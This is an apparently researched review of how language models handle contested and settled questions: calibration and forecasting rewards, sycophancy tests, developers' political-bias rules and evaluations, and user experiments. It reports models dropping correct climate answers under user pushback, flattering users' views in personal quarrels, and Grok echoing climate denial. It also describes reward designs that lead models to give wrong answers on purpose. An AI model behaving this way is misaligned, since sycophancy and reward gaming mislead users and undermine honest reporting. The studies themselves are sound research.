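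| Training | Accuracy on the training task | Calibration error on the training task | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward for correct answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The combined reward almost eliminated the calibration error on the training task with little loss of accuracy. On the other tasks it did much better than the usual reward, but the model's confidence was still off by about 21 points. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right. On a question about wages, this would be like telling one user that large job losses are 70% likely and another that negligible losses are 70% likely.

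Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, worked out which rewards encourage models to answer wrongly on purpose. One such reward adds the logarithmic score to the reward for a correct answer. If the model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.5 + ln(0.5), or about −0.19, while an answer that is certainly wrong, given with almost no confidence, scores about 0. Under the reward used by Damani and colleagues, the best answer has an expected reward of 0.25 and the wrong one scores 0. Tan and colleagues found that models trained on practical datasets can also cheat in this way. Their proofs assume that every question has a well-defined set of correct answers.

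### Training on forecasts

Forecasting questions resemble contested ones more closely because informed people often disagree about what will happen, though the outcome later shows whose forecast was more accurate. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, on 7,076 questions about politics, economics and other news. One question was whether US consumer prices in March 2026 would be at least 4% higher than a year earlier. The model read only news published before a cutoff date, gave a probability, and received a reward based on what happened.

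On 965 new questions, training with the Brier score reduced the average penalty from 0.186 to 0.165. About 28.5% of the events happened, so predicting 28.5% every time would have scored about 0.204. The logarithmic rule gave the lowest calibration error, 0.043, down from 0.110. Another rule, which is most sensitive to errors near 50%, reduced it only to 0.095. All five rules tested reward accurate probabilities in theory. Most of the comparison rests on a single training run per rule, so the differences between them are uncertain.

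Rewarding forecasts can also fail to make a model's probabilities accurate. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains agents to update forecasts over time, proves that its reward favours accurate probabilities only if no information about the outcome has leaked into what the model reads. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a model based on a single actual outcome can teach it to rationalise outcomes. If an event with a 30% chance happens, a forecast of 90% earns a higher reward than the correct forecast of 30%. This evens out only over many questions, and too much training on the same ones can push forecasts toward 0% or 100%, as *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes.

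### Whether models reproduce experts' confidence

Where experts have published their confidence, researchers can compare it with a model's. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, labels many of its statements with low, medium, high or very high confidence. The labels reflect the quantity and quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. *ClimateX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023) collected 8,094 of these statements and asked three models to supply the labels for 300 of them.

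GPT-4 chose the right IPCC confidence label 47% of the time after seeing four examples, compared with 36.3% for three people without expertise. When the IPCC's confidence rose by one level, GPT-4's rating rose by only about a third of a level on average. All three models overstated the experts' confidence in statements with low or medium labels. They also did better on a report published before GPT-3.5's training data ended than on two later ones, which suggests that they had partly memorized the labels.

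Those models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the test is still useful. The main cause of global warming is settled, while the IPCC has only low or medium confidence in many other statements about the climate. A developer who tried to avoid false balance by training a model to sound certain about everything in climate science would teach it to misreport how confident experts are.

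A model that reproduced the IPCC's labels perfectly would report the experts' judgement accurately, which is often what a user wants. But it would not necessarily be calibrated, because the labels are not probabilities.

### Whether the user's opinion changes the number

A model that states probabilities can still be sycophantic by moving them toward the user's view. *BASIL* measured this by asking models for a probability when the prompt contained no opinion, a named third person's opinion, or the user's own opinion. The questions included whether an action in a short story was moral, which has no agreed answer.

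The results are average changes in log odds. From a starting probability of 50%, the user's opinion would move Claude Haiku 4.5 to about 54%, GPT-4o mini to 60% and the smallest Llama model to 76%. A third person's opinion would move GPT-4o mini to 58%, so most of its shift may come from treating any opinion as evidence. A slightly larger Llama model would hardly move in response to a third person's opinion but would move to about 63% in response to the user's, which looks much more like sycophancy.

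*BASIL* also gives a way to build preference pairs without an annotator's opinion. Suppose a model thinks it 40% likely that a wage law cost jobs. It also thinks that a restaurant owner would report cutting shifts with a probability of 60% if the law did cost jobs, and 30% if it didn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, then gives

(0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 57%

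If the model gives 60% in one answer and 80% in another, the 60% answer is marked as preferred in the pair because it is closer to 57%. Training the smallest Llama model this way reduced the shift caused by the user's opinion, so a starting figure of 50% would rise to 67% instead of 76%. Like consistency training, the method preserves any lean in the model's original estimate (40% in this example).

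Confidence scores may still warn users that a model has deferred to them. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, asked older models to predict how conversations would end. When users always suggested wrong answers, accuracy fell by 21 to 45 percentage points, but the confidence scores predicted the models' mistakes better, with the Brier penalty falling by 0.07 to 0.10. This evidence is limited because the researchers adjusted the confidence scores statistically for each mix of right and wrong suggestions, which a developer would not know in advance. Low confidence in every answer also earns a good Brier score when nearly all the answers are wrong.

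*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) reports a less favourable result. When other people's answers pushed models off a correct answer, the models gave the new, wrong answer an average probability of 0.92. This is their probability of producing the answer, which can differ from the confidence they would state.

### When nothing shows who was right

Except for *BASIL*'s pairs, every training method described above depends on a known answer or outcome. The effect of California's wage law on jobs may never be known. Turtel and colleagues left out any question that later news could not clearly settle, so their training data excludes disputes of this kind.

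A developer could replace the question with a related forecast, such as whether California's fast-food restaurants will employ fewer people next December than this December. The developer will be able to check the answer, but employment could fall because of a recession. The model could instead forecast whether the next study will find a job loss above 1%. This forecast is closer to the user's question, but training on it rewards the model for predicting what researchers will publish, including any errors they share.

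The hope is that training a model on forecasts will also improve its calibration on questions that never resolve. Damani's experiment gives reason for caution, because an error of 0.21 remained on unfamiliar tasks even though those tasks had correct answers. Nobody could measure the error on questions that never resolve.

Experts' answers are another possible substitute. Developers could score a model on how well it predicts a panel's vote, but it would learn to predict the share of experts who agree, with all the problems described above. A related method, reciprocal scoring, rewards forecasters for matching another group's forecasts. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews an experiment in which people scored this way gave more accurate forecasts than people who were not scored. Their forecasts were slightly less accurate than those of people scored on actual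 outcomes, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Peer prediction applies a similar idea to language models, using other models' answers in place of a known truth. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) reports that this method discourages deception by a single model, but the paper's theorems do not cover models that collude. Even without colluding, models trained on much the same text might all lean toward one view of the minimum wage, and each could then earn a good score by predicting that the others would share that view.

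### Probabilities for moral theories

For moral questions, some philosophers propose dividing one's confidence, or credence, among moral theories. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, describe a version in which each theory t gives an action a a value t(a), and c(t) is the credence in that theory. The credences add up to 1. One common way to combine them is

expected value of a = Σ c(t) × t(a)

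For example, someone might have 60% credence in a theory on which eating meat is harmless and slightly good (+1), and 40% in one on which it is seriously wrong (−10). If not eating meat has a value of 0 on both theories, eating it has an expected value of 0.6 − 4 = −3.4, so they should avoid meat even though they think eating it is probably permissible. With only 10% credence in the stricter theory, the expected value is still negative (0.9 − 1 = −0.1), so a theory they mostly reject can change what they should do if it assigns large enough values.

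*MET* (2026), a project on moral reasoning in several languages, offers models a choice of approaches to moral uncertainty. That choice is itself a moral question. In this example, choosing the most probable answer would permit eating meat, but maximising expected value would not.

A model could use this framework to explain how someone's conclusion depends on her credences, but training it to state the right credences is much harder. No event will show that a credence of 60% was too high, so a scoring rule has no outcome to score it against. Szabo and Modgil note that AI research often uses the share of people who endorse a theory as its credence. This repeats the mistake of treating a vote as a probability. If 48% of philosophers think eating meat is permissible, it does not follow that there is a 48% chance that it is.

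### Vague hedging

A model trained with a penalty for overconfidence might avoid numbers and say that a wage increase "may affect employment in some cases", which is almost certainly true but tells the user very little. Band and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem, and attributed part of their models' higher accuracy on biographies to a larger share of less precise claims.

Words such as "likely" are also hard to score because they first have to be converted into numbers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models read the same phrase as a higher probability when they already believe the statement. A grader model that believes minimum wages eliminate few jobs might therefore read "probably eliminates few jobs" as 80% and "probably eliminates many jobs" as 65%. Its opinion would then affect the reward even though both answers use the word "probably".

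Stating confidence as a number has drawbacks too. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that stated confidence may be learned rhetoric, and that users may trust a precise figure too much. A developer can still check the numbers for consistency if the claim specifies a place, a period and a size of effect. For example, a model might give a 60% chance that a $20 minimum wage reduces fast-food employment in a state by more than 1% within two years, and a 25% chance that it does so by more than 3%. The second probability should not be higher than the first, and neither should change when the user says which answer she hopes to hear.

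## Tests of released models and the developers' written rules

Companies that release assistants have to decide how to treat the user in the minimum-wage example, even though researchers have not agreed on a method. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules about this and tests of how their models handle politics.

### Anthropic's character traits

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets out how the company wants its assistant to behave. Claude should keep to the facts, use neutral terms and avoid volunteering political opinions. Where there is no empirical or moral consensus, it should try to represent several perspectives. If a user asks for the best case for a viewpoint, Claude should usually be able to make it in terms its supporters would recognise.

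Anthropic includes these rules in the system prompt, the instructions given to Claude before a conversation begins. It also uses character training, in which reinforcement learning rewards answers that come closer to a set of written traits. Annotators don't have to choose a view on wages, but someone at Anthropic has to write the traits. One trait is to try to avoid strong partisan stances on complex issues where the model believes reasonable people can disagree. Another is that nobody should be able to tell from its answers whether it is conservative or liberal. A third, on topics that might involve biases, includes the words "it's not my place to push humans to challenge their perspectives".

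The third trait limits what a model can learn from anti-sycophancy data. If a user says that a higher minimum wage destroys jobs, the model would violate the trait by urging the user to reconsider, but not by reporting the estimates by Clemens and Dube and leaving the conclusion to the user. The trait therefore rules out a contrarian model and favours answers that take no side.

This trait is less suitable when the user is plainly mistaken. If someone denies that humans are warming the planet, Claude should still correct them, because Anthropic also asks for factual accuracy. But a grader that scored answers on this trait alone might give a higher score to a reply that lists temperature data and never mentions the mistake.

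The trait about not seeming conservative or liberal has a similar problem. Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to say that warming is mostly human-caused, so a reader might think a model that says so is liberal. On that question, the model could avoid seeming conservative or liberal only by being vague.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a longer statement of intended values from January 2026, handles this better. It keeps the reticence about hot-button issues but applies it mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so, even if the answer is unwelcome. This is close to the epistemic criterion Hand defended for schools, and it shares the difficulty of deciding when the evidence is clear enough.

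### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. The first version, *Model Spec* (2024), says that strict rules were the wrong tool for controversial topics, so the company relied on default behaviours. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" as one of these defaults. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* records that the February 2025 version included "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't be sycophantic".

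OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says a model should describe the significant views on a disputed topic and give each attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. On moral questions, the model should generally explain the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, but it should clearly say that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong. It should not change its stance just to agree with the user.

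Users can override some of these defaults. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only an explicit instruction can override objectivity. A user who remarks that minimum wages destroy jobs should therefore get the same account of the evidence as everyone else, but a user who asks for an essay arguing that position should get the essay. This is a sensible way to make a model steerable without making it sycophantic.

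OpenAI also argues that making a model more intelligent will not settle which ethical trade-offs it should make, so people need written rules that they can read and dispute. It does not want models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But staying neutral also requires moral judgement, because somebody had to decide that a model should condemn human rights violations and stay neutral on most other moral questions. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Model Spec, dozens of people have written parts of it, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Their opinions can influence the model through their choice of which questions to treat as open.

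Rules that require neutrality can also lead to false balance. OpenAI's wording offers some protection, since the model should give little attention to a view with little evidence. But the attention a view gets also depends on its acceptance, and a model that took this to mean acceptance by the public could give a popular mistake too much attention.

An earlier version of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, presented mainstream climate science alongside discredited claims after its developers adjusted it to seem more "politically neutral", according to The Daily Climate's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot downplays climate risks, boosting fringe views*. Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* quotes an answer in which Grok called climate change a serious threat but added that its immediacy "depends on perspective, geography, and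 timeframe". OpenAI's models follow different rules, so Grok's behavior is not evidence that they would do the same.

### Comparing OpenAI's rules with public preferences

OpenAI has also checked whether the public agrees with its rules. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries read prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible answers to each. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time on average. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

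The 80% figure is weaker support for the rules than it seems. Participants never read the Model Spec, so they were agreeing with one model's interpretation of it. OpenAI notes that this model's earlier training included data related to human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. The company also chose the prompts, and every participant had to read English. Some of the disagreement was about political content, where it matters most whose opinion the rules express.

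OpenAI adopted some of the changes the rankings suggested and postponed or rejected others. It had good reasons not to follow the rankings automatically. Participants ranked answers to particular prompts and did not have to consider, for example, whether a permissive rule would make mass political persuasion easier. A majority might also prefer an answer that treats a conspiracy theory too favorably.

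Models do not always follow their developers' written rules. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering all the text-related parts of the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. GPT-5 Thinking scored highest, at 89%, but it was also the grader. The test covers everything from safety to writing style, so these scores are weak evidence of how the models handle contested questions.

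### Anthropic's paired-prompt test

To test for political bias, Anthropic gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing sides. One might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of a higher minimum wage and the other for an essay against it. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and the tasks include essays, stories, jokes and analyses of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers in three ways:

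- **Even-handedness:** whether both answers are helpful, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.
- **Opposing perspectives:** whether an answer acknowledges the other side, for example through caveats or counterarguments.
- **Refusals:** whether the model declines to help.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The top four are too close to rank. Developers have since released newer versions of most of these models, so the scores mainly show what the test can detect.

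The Claude models ran with a system prompt telling them to behave as Anthropic's rules require, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran with no system prompt. Anthropic found that system prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness, so part of Claude's lead over GPT-5 may come from the prompt.

The scores also depended on the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness for 92% of individual pairs, compared with 85% agreement between human graders in a similar exercise, but two models can agree because they share a bias. They differed most on Llama 4. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes gave a pair a good mark when one answer only said that the issue was complex and people disagreed, while Claude marked such pairs down for not doing what the user asked. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on whether that kind of answer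 counts as neutral.

The test measures whether a model treats opposing requests equally, not whether it has a political lean. A model could write equally good essays for and against a $20 minimum wage and still favor the $20 minimum every time a user made it choose.

A sycophantic model could also do well, because if it agreed as warmly with supporters of the increase as with opponents, its answers would have similar depth and engagement. The measure of opposing perspectives is more likely to detect this, and scores on it were much lower. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged the other side in 46% of its answers, Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, Grok 4 in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%. But a low score is not always a fault, since someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want the other side's case in it.

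Equal treatment can be the wrong goal on a settled but politicised question. An honest model cannot give equally strong evidence for and against human-caused warming, so the test could penalise it for being accurate if the paired requests were on that topic. The test therefore works best on policy questions where both sides have a reasonable case.

### OpenAI's test of political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a more direct test of whether a model adopts the user's slant. The test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal question to an emotionally charged conservative one. On immigration, the charged liberal version refers to "racist border militarization" and the charged conservative version says that the country is being invaded.

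GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers for five kinds of bias. Two are dismissing the user's view in ways that go beyond factual disagreement and amplifying it by repeating its slant in stronger language. The grader penalises both, so a model cannot improve its score by dismissing users' views instead of amplifying them. The other three are presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than another without being asked to, and refusing to answer without a good reason.

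Bias scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias. All the models stayed nearly objective on neutral or mildly slanted questions and showed moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions affected them more than charged conservative ones. This could mean that the models amplify liberal views more readily or that the liberal questions used stronger language.

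The scores measure how far a model's answers are from OpenAI's own idea of objectivity. The company wrote reference answers to illustrate the Model Spec and used them to develop and check the grading instructions. In *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* (2025), the technology journalist Benj Edwards objects that the paper uses the language of objectivity but describes something else. The criticism seems fair, because most of the five categories concern how a model talks about politics, and a model could do well on them while getting its facts wrong.

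OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use show signs of political bias. This is less reassuring about political conversations than about the service as a whole, since most people use ChatGPT for other things. If one response in 1,000 were about politics, for example, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that a tenth of the political responses showed signs of bias.

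Harrison (2025) reports a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in how popular models discuss contentious topics. This is consistent with the leftward tilt in some reward models, although perceived bias can differ from measured bias.

### Giving a model both sides of a moral conflict

The companies' political tests leave out most of the moral questions people bring to a chatbot, many of which are about their own quarrels. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on such disputes in *ELEPHANT*. They collected 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing posts where readers had sided with the writer. They then used GPT-4o to rewrite each story from the other person's point of view.

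Each model read both versions separately and had to say whether the narrator was at fault. The score is the share of conflicts in which the model cleared both narrators:

moral sycophancy = conflicts in which both narrators are cleared / all conflicts

With this design, the researchers do not have to decide who was right. A model could disagree with Reddit every time and still score zero, as long as it blamed the same person whoever told the story. On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48% of cases. The table also shows how often they emotionally validated both narrators, or accepted both narrators' framing of the conflict, when they could answer freely.

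| Model | Cleared both | Validated both | Accepted both framings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15% | 52% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 47% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 69% | 74% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% | 64% | 80% |
| Average of all 11 | 48% | 60% | 76% |

GPT-5 rarely cleared both people of blame, but it usually accepted both accounts of what the quarrel was about, which a developer who looked only at its verdicts would have missed.

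The 48% figure probably includes some reasonable answers. The models could give only two verdicts, so a model that judged that neither person had behaved badly had to clear both. GPT-4o may also have made some wrongdoers more sympathetic when it retold their stories. The score also cannot detect a contrarian model, because a model that blamed every narrator would score zero. Counting the conflicts in which a model blames both people would be an easy check for this. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better or worse.

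Cheng and colleagues also reduced moral sycophancy through training. They used DPO on a collection of everyday dilemmas with yes-or-no answers to train four models to favour honesty, responsibility, self-expression or trust. The model trained to favour responsibility had the best score, 23%. A model that favours responsibility has a basis for giving both parties the same verdict. But the developer had to choose that value, and a model trained to favour self-expression might reach different verdicts just as consistently.

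A model could instead refuse to take sides, which would fit OpenAI's rule on moral questions. This may be less useful in a personal quarrel than in a debate about eating meat, because someone asking about a quarrel may need to hear that they should apologise.

### Whether models keep to settled answers

Both companies' rules are clearer about established facts, but models do not reliably follow them when users push back. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published a study that tested up to 33 models on nine sets of climate and environmental questions (Das, 2026, *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*). The best models answered 88% to 96% of textbook-style questions correctly.

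The researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 of the models, first by disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally by presenting fabricated evidence. Every model changed some of its answers, and accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) reports that some models ended up agreeing with falsehoods, even denying that carbon dioxide is the main cause of climate change.

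About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first disagreement, but the share of all challenged answers that changed at that point was smaller. If models gave up about a third of the correct answers that the researchers challenged, they gave up roughly a quarter of them at the first disagreement.

The timing matters because the models had received no evidence, real or fake, at the first objection. There is also no doubt about which answer the models should have kept on a settled question, so this is much clearer evidence of sycophancy than a change of view on the minimum wage would be.

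A model can also follow a user's views before any argument begins. In a test by the campaign group Global Witness, Grok gave climate denial content to a simulated user who seemed to distrust science, according to The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* (2025). ChatGPT's answers also varied with the user's apparent beliefs.

Training models never to back down would not solve this problem, because users sometimes have good evidence. The UNESCO study suggests that current models would often fail to recognise it. When the researchers gave models a scientific claim and asked whether a piece of evidence supported it or counted against it, the best models were right only 71% to 77% of the time. Heath (2026) also reports this result in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*.

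### The US government's definition of neutrality

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that sets two principles for language models bought by federal agencies. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be nonpartisan and not favour ideological dogmas. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

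The truth-seeking principle would suit most of the methods for training calibrated answers. The neutrality principle is harder to apply neutrally, because the only dogma it names is diversity, equity and inclusion, which American conservatives generally oppose. The order's introduction also objects to models that incorporate concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Whether unconscious bias affects hiring is partly an empirical question, and a developer would be taking a side on it by training a model either to dismiss the idea as dogma or to treat it as proven.

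Human-caused warming could raise a similar problem. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same day as the order, recommended removing references to climate change from a federal framework for managing AI risks. The order does not tell developers to play down climate science, and its truth-seeking principle should protect accurate answers. But the officials who apply the order work for an administration that disputes some of what climate experts consider settled.

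The order gives developers considerable freedom in how they comply. They can disclose a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations, so documents like the Model Spec and the results of paired-prompt tests could help them comply. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance telling agencies to obtain basic documentation from vendors and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. The guidance does not set a minimum score for models on any test of political bias.

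Disclosure is a better requirement than a list of approved opinions, because outsiders can read and challenge the rules. Vendors may still train their models to avoid anything an official might object to, especially since the order provides for charging them decommissioning costs if an agency cancels a contract over a violation. The order covers only federal purchases, but a company that sells the same model to everyone would pass those changes on to the public.

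## Experiments on how readers respond to disagreement, balance and uncertainty

A model can follow its developer's rules perfectly and still leave people misinformed. For example, a user who thinks a higher minimum wage destroys jobs might dismiss a model that disagrees, or conclude from a balanced answer that economists know nothing about wages. Researchers have tested such reactions by randomly assigning people to receive different kinds of answers.

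### Answers that agree

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans on personal conflicts. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute from a Reddit post whose poster had been blamed by other users. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the poster's behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. The table gives the effect of endorsement compared with criticism, in points on a seven-point scale.

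| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the stated source | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement.

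People nevertheless rated the endorsements 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the live chat they were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again after an endorsement. This fits annotators' preference for agreement. Neither a warm tone nor telling people that a human had written the reply significantly affected how they judged the conflict.

The experiments had no group that received neutral advice or no advice, so they don't show how much of the gap between ratings after endorsement and after criticism comes from flattery. Suppose people would rate themselves 4 out of 7 without advice, 4.3 after an endorsement and 3.3 after criticism. The gap would be 1 point, and flattery would account for 0.3 of it.

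*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a group without advice. The 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, including investments, forecasts, gifts to strangers and support for public policies. They first said which way they were leaning. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet talking to it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people apart. A chatbot told to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but it did not push them apart compared with no chat.

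Conlon and Schwardmann think that users learn something from the arguments and discount the flattery. On tasks with correct answers, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. The result is less clearly good for contested questions, because two people who disagree about the minimum wage will also move closer together if both adopt the model's opinion, and there are no agreed correct answers to show whether that has happened.

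Both sets of results may be right. People probably have more reason to want approval in a quarrel than in an investment task, and a chatbot can give them useful facts about investments but not about the person they are quarrelling with.

### Answers that disagree

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) comes closest to testing the behavior that anti-sycophancy training is meant to produce. In the experiment, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The questions were whether social media companies should moderate content more strongly, whether a four-day week should become standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. The "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits, to disagree respectfully where appropriate, and to keep its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it.

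The first column of figures in the table comes from a separate test in which a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's factual answers. The other two columns give the share of discussions after which people held a stronger opinion and the share after which they felt less confident in their opinion.

| Version | Correct after pressure | Opinion strengthened | Confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|
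| Objective | 81.9% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

On five-point scales, people rated the objective version 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. They changed their opinions at about the same rate with every version. The fall in confidence is suggestive, but the overall test narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. Confidence also fell fairly often with the strongly sycophantic version.

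Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the model expressed it. If the problem is tone, developers can write warmer preferred answers for anti-sycophancy data, but if people dislike being contradicted however politely, users will keep giving higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them made their attitudes less so. Participants disliked the challenging chatbots and considered them highly biased, but considered the sycophantic ones unbiased. A user's complaint that a model is biased is therefore weak evidence that it is.

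A University of Michigan study publicised in September 2026 also found that people often discount an AI that disagrees with them. But disagreement can also go with a larger change of mind. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people ranked options before and after receiving advice from an AI. Those who had disagreed with the AI most thought its advice was less correct than others did, but they also moved further toward it.

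Both findings can hold, because a smaller fraction of a larger gap can still be a larger change. A user who starts 10 percentage points above the model's estimate of the chance of job losses and closes half the gap moves 5 points. One who starts 40 points above it and closes a quarter of the gap moves 10 points, despite discounting the advice more heavily.

Disagreement can also change political attitudes. In *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026), chatbots argued against the most polarised views of 1,035 people, whose positions became less polarised. *How AI Sources Can Increase Openness Opposing Views* found in four experiments with 2,061 people that participants were more receptive to opposing messages from an AI than from a human, and that they considered the AI less biased and less intent on persuading them.

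Moving people toward the evidence is good when a question is settled. But experts disagree about the minimum wage, so a model that disagrees with users about it could make their opinions more moderate without making them more accurate.

### Answers that lean to one side

If a model's answers can change opinions, a bias in its training data can influence its users. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's answers changed the opinions of 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats. Each participant talked to a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. The conversations covered obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve.

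On topics that conservatives usually support, the conservative model moved Democrats toward support. Compared with the neutral model, it multiplied their odds of a larger shift in that direction by about 2.7 (e^0.98, from a regression coefficient of 0.98). The liberal model roughly halved those odds for Republicans.

Participants also divided a city budget among four services. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

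Just over half of the people who talked to a biased model recognised the bias. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that recognising it protected them, though the sample may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. The biased models used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different considerations, with the conservative model talking more about security, for example. An annotator who checked each sentence for accuracy could easily miss this kind of slant.

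Even the neutral model, which had declined to take a side on 76% of the questions in a political quiz, moved members of both parties in a liberal direction on policies that liberals usually support. Its descriptions may have leaned left, or people may have liked these policies once they knew what they were. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, so a change of opinion after a neutral answer does not prove opinion leakage.

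### Answers that present both sides

Balance can please readers and still mislead them. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, told participants how many members of an expert panel favoured each side of several issues. Those who also read a comment from one expert on each side distinguished less clearly between issues on which the experts largely agreed and issues on which they were divided. They were also less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy, even where the consensus was strong.

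Everyone in the experiment had the numbers needed to correct the impression. Adding an expert count to a two-sided answer therefore does not reliably correct false balance. If a model quoted one scientist who blames humans for global warming and one who does not, readers might still think experts are more divided than they are, even if the model added that 98.7% of climate experts agree with the first. Giving the figure without the quotations would be safer. On the $9 minimum wage, where the economists' panel split 13 to 12, a comment from each side would give roughly the right impression.

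Readers generally see balanced answers as fairer. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had 10,007 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Members of both parties saw a left-leaning slant in this Stanford study, which Harrison reported. When the researchers told models to be neutral, the answers expressed more ambivalence and people saw less slant. Republicans also became slightly more interested in using the models.

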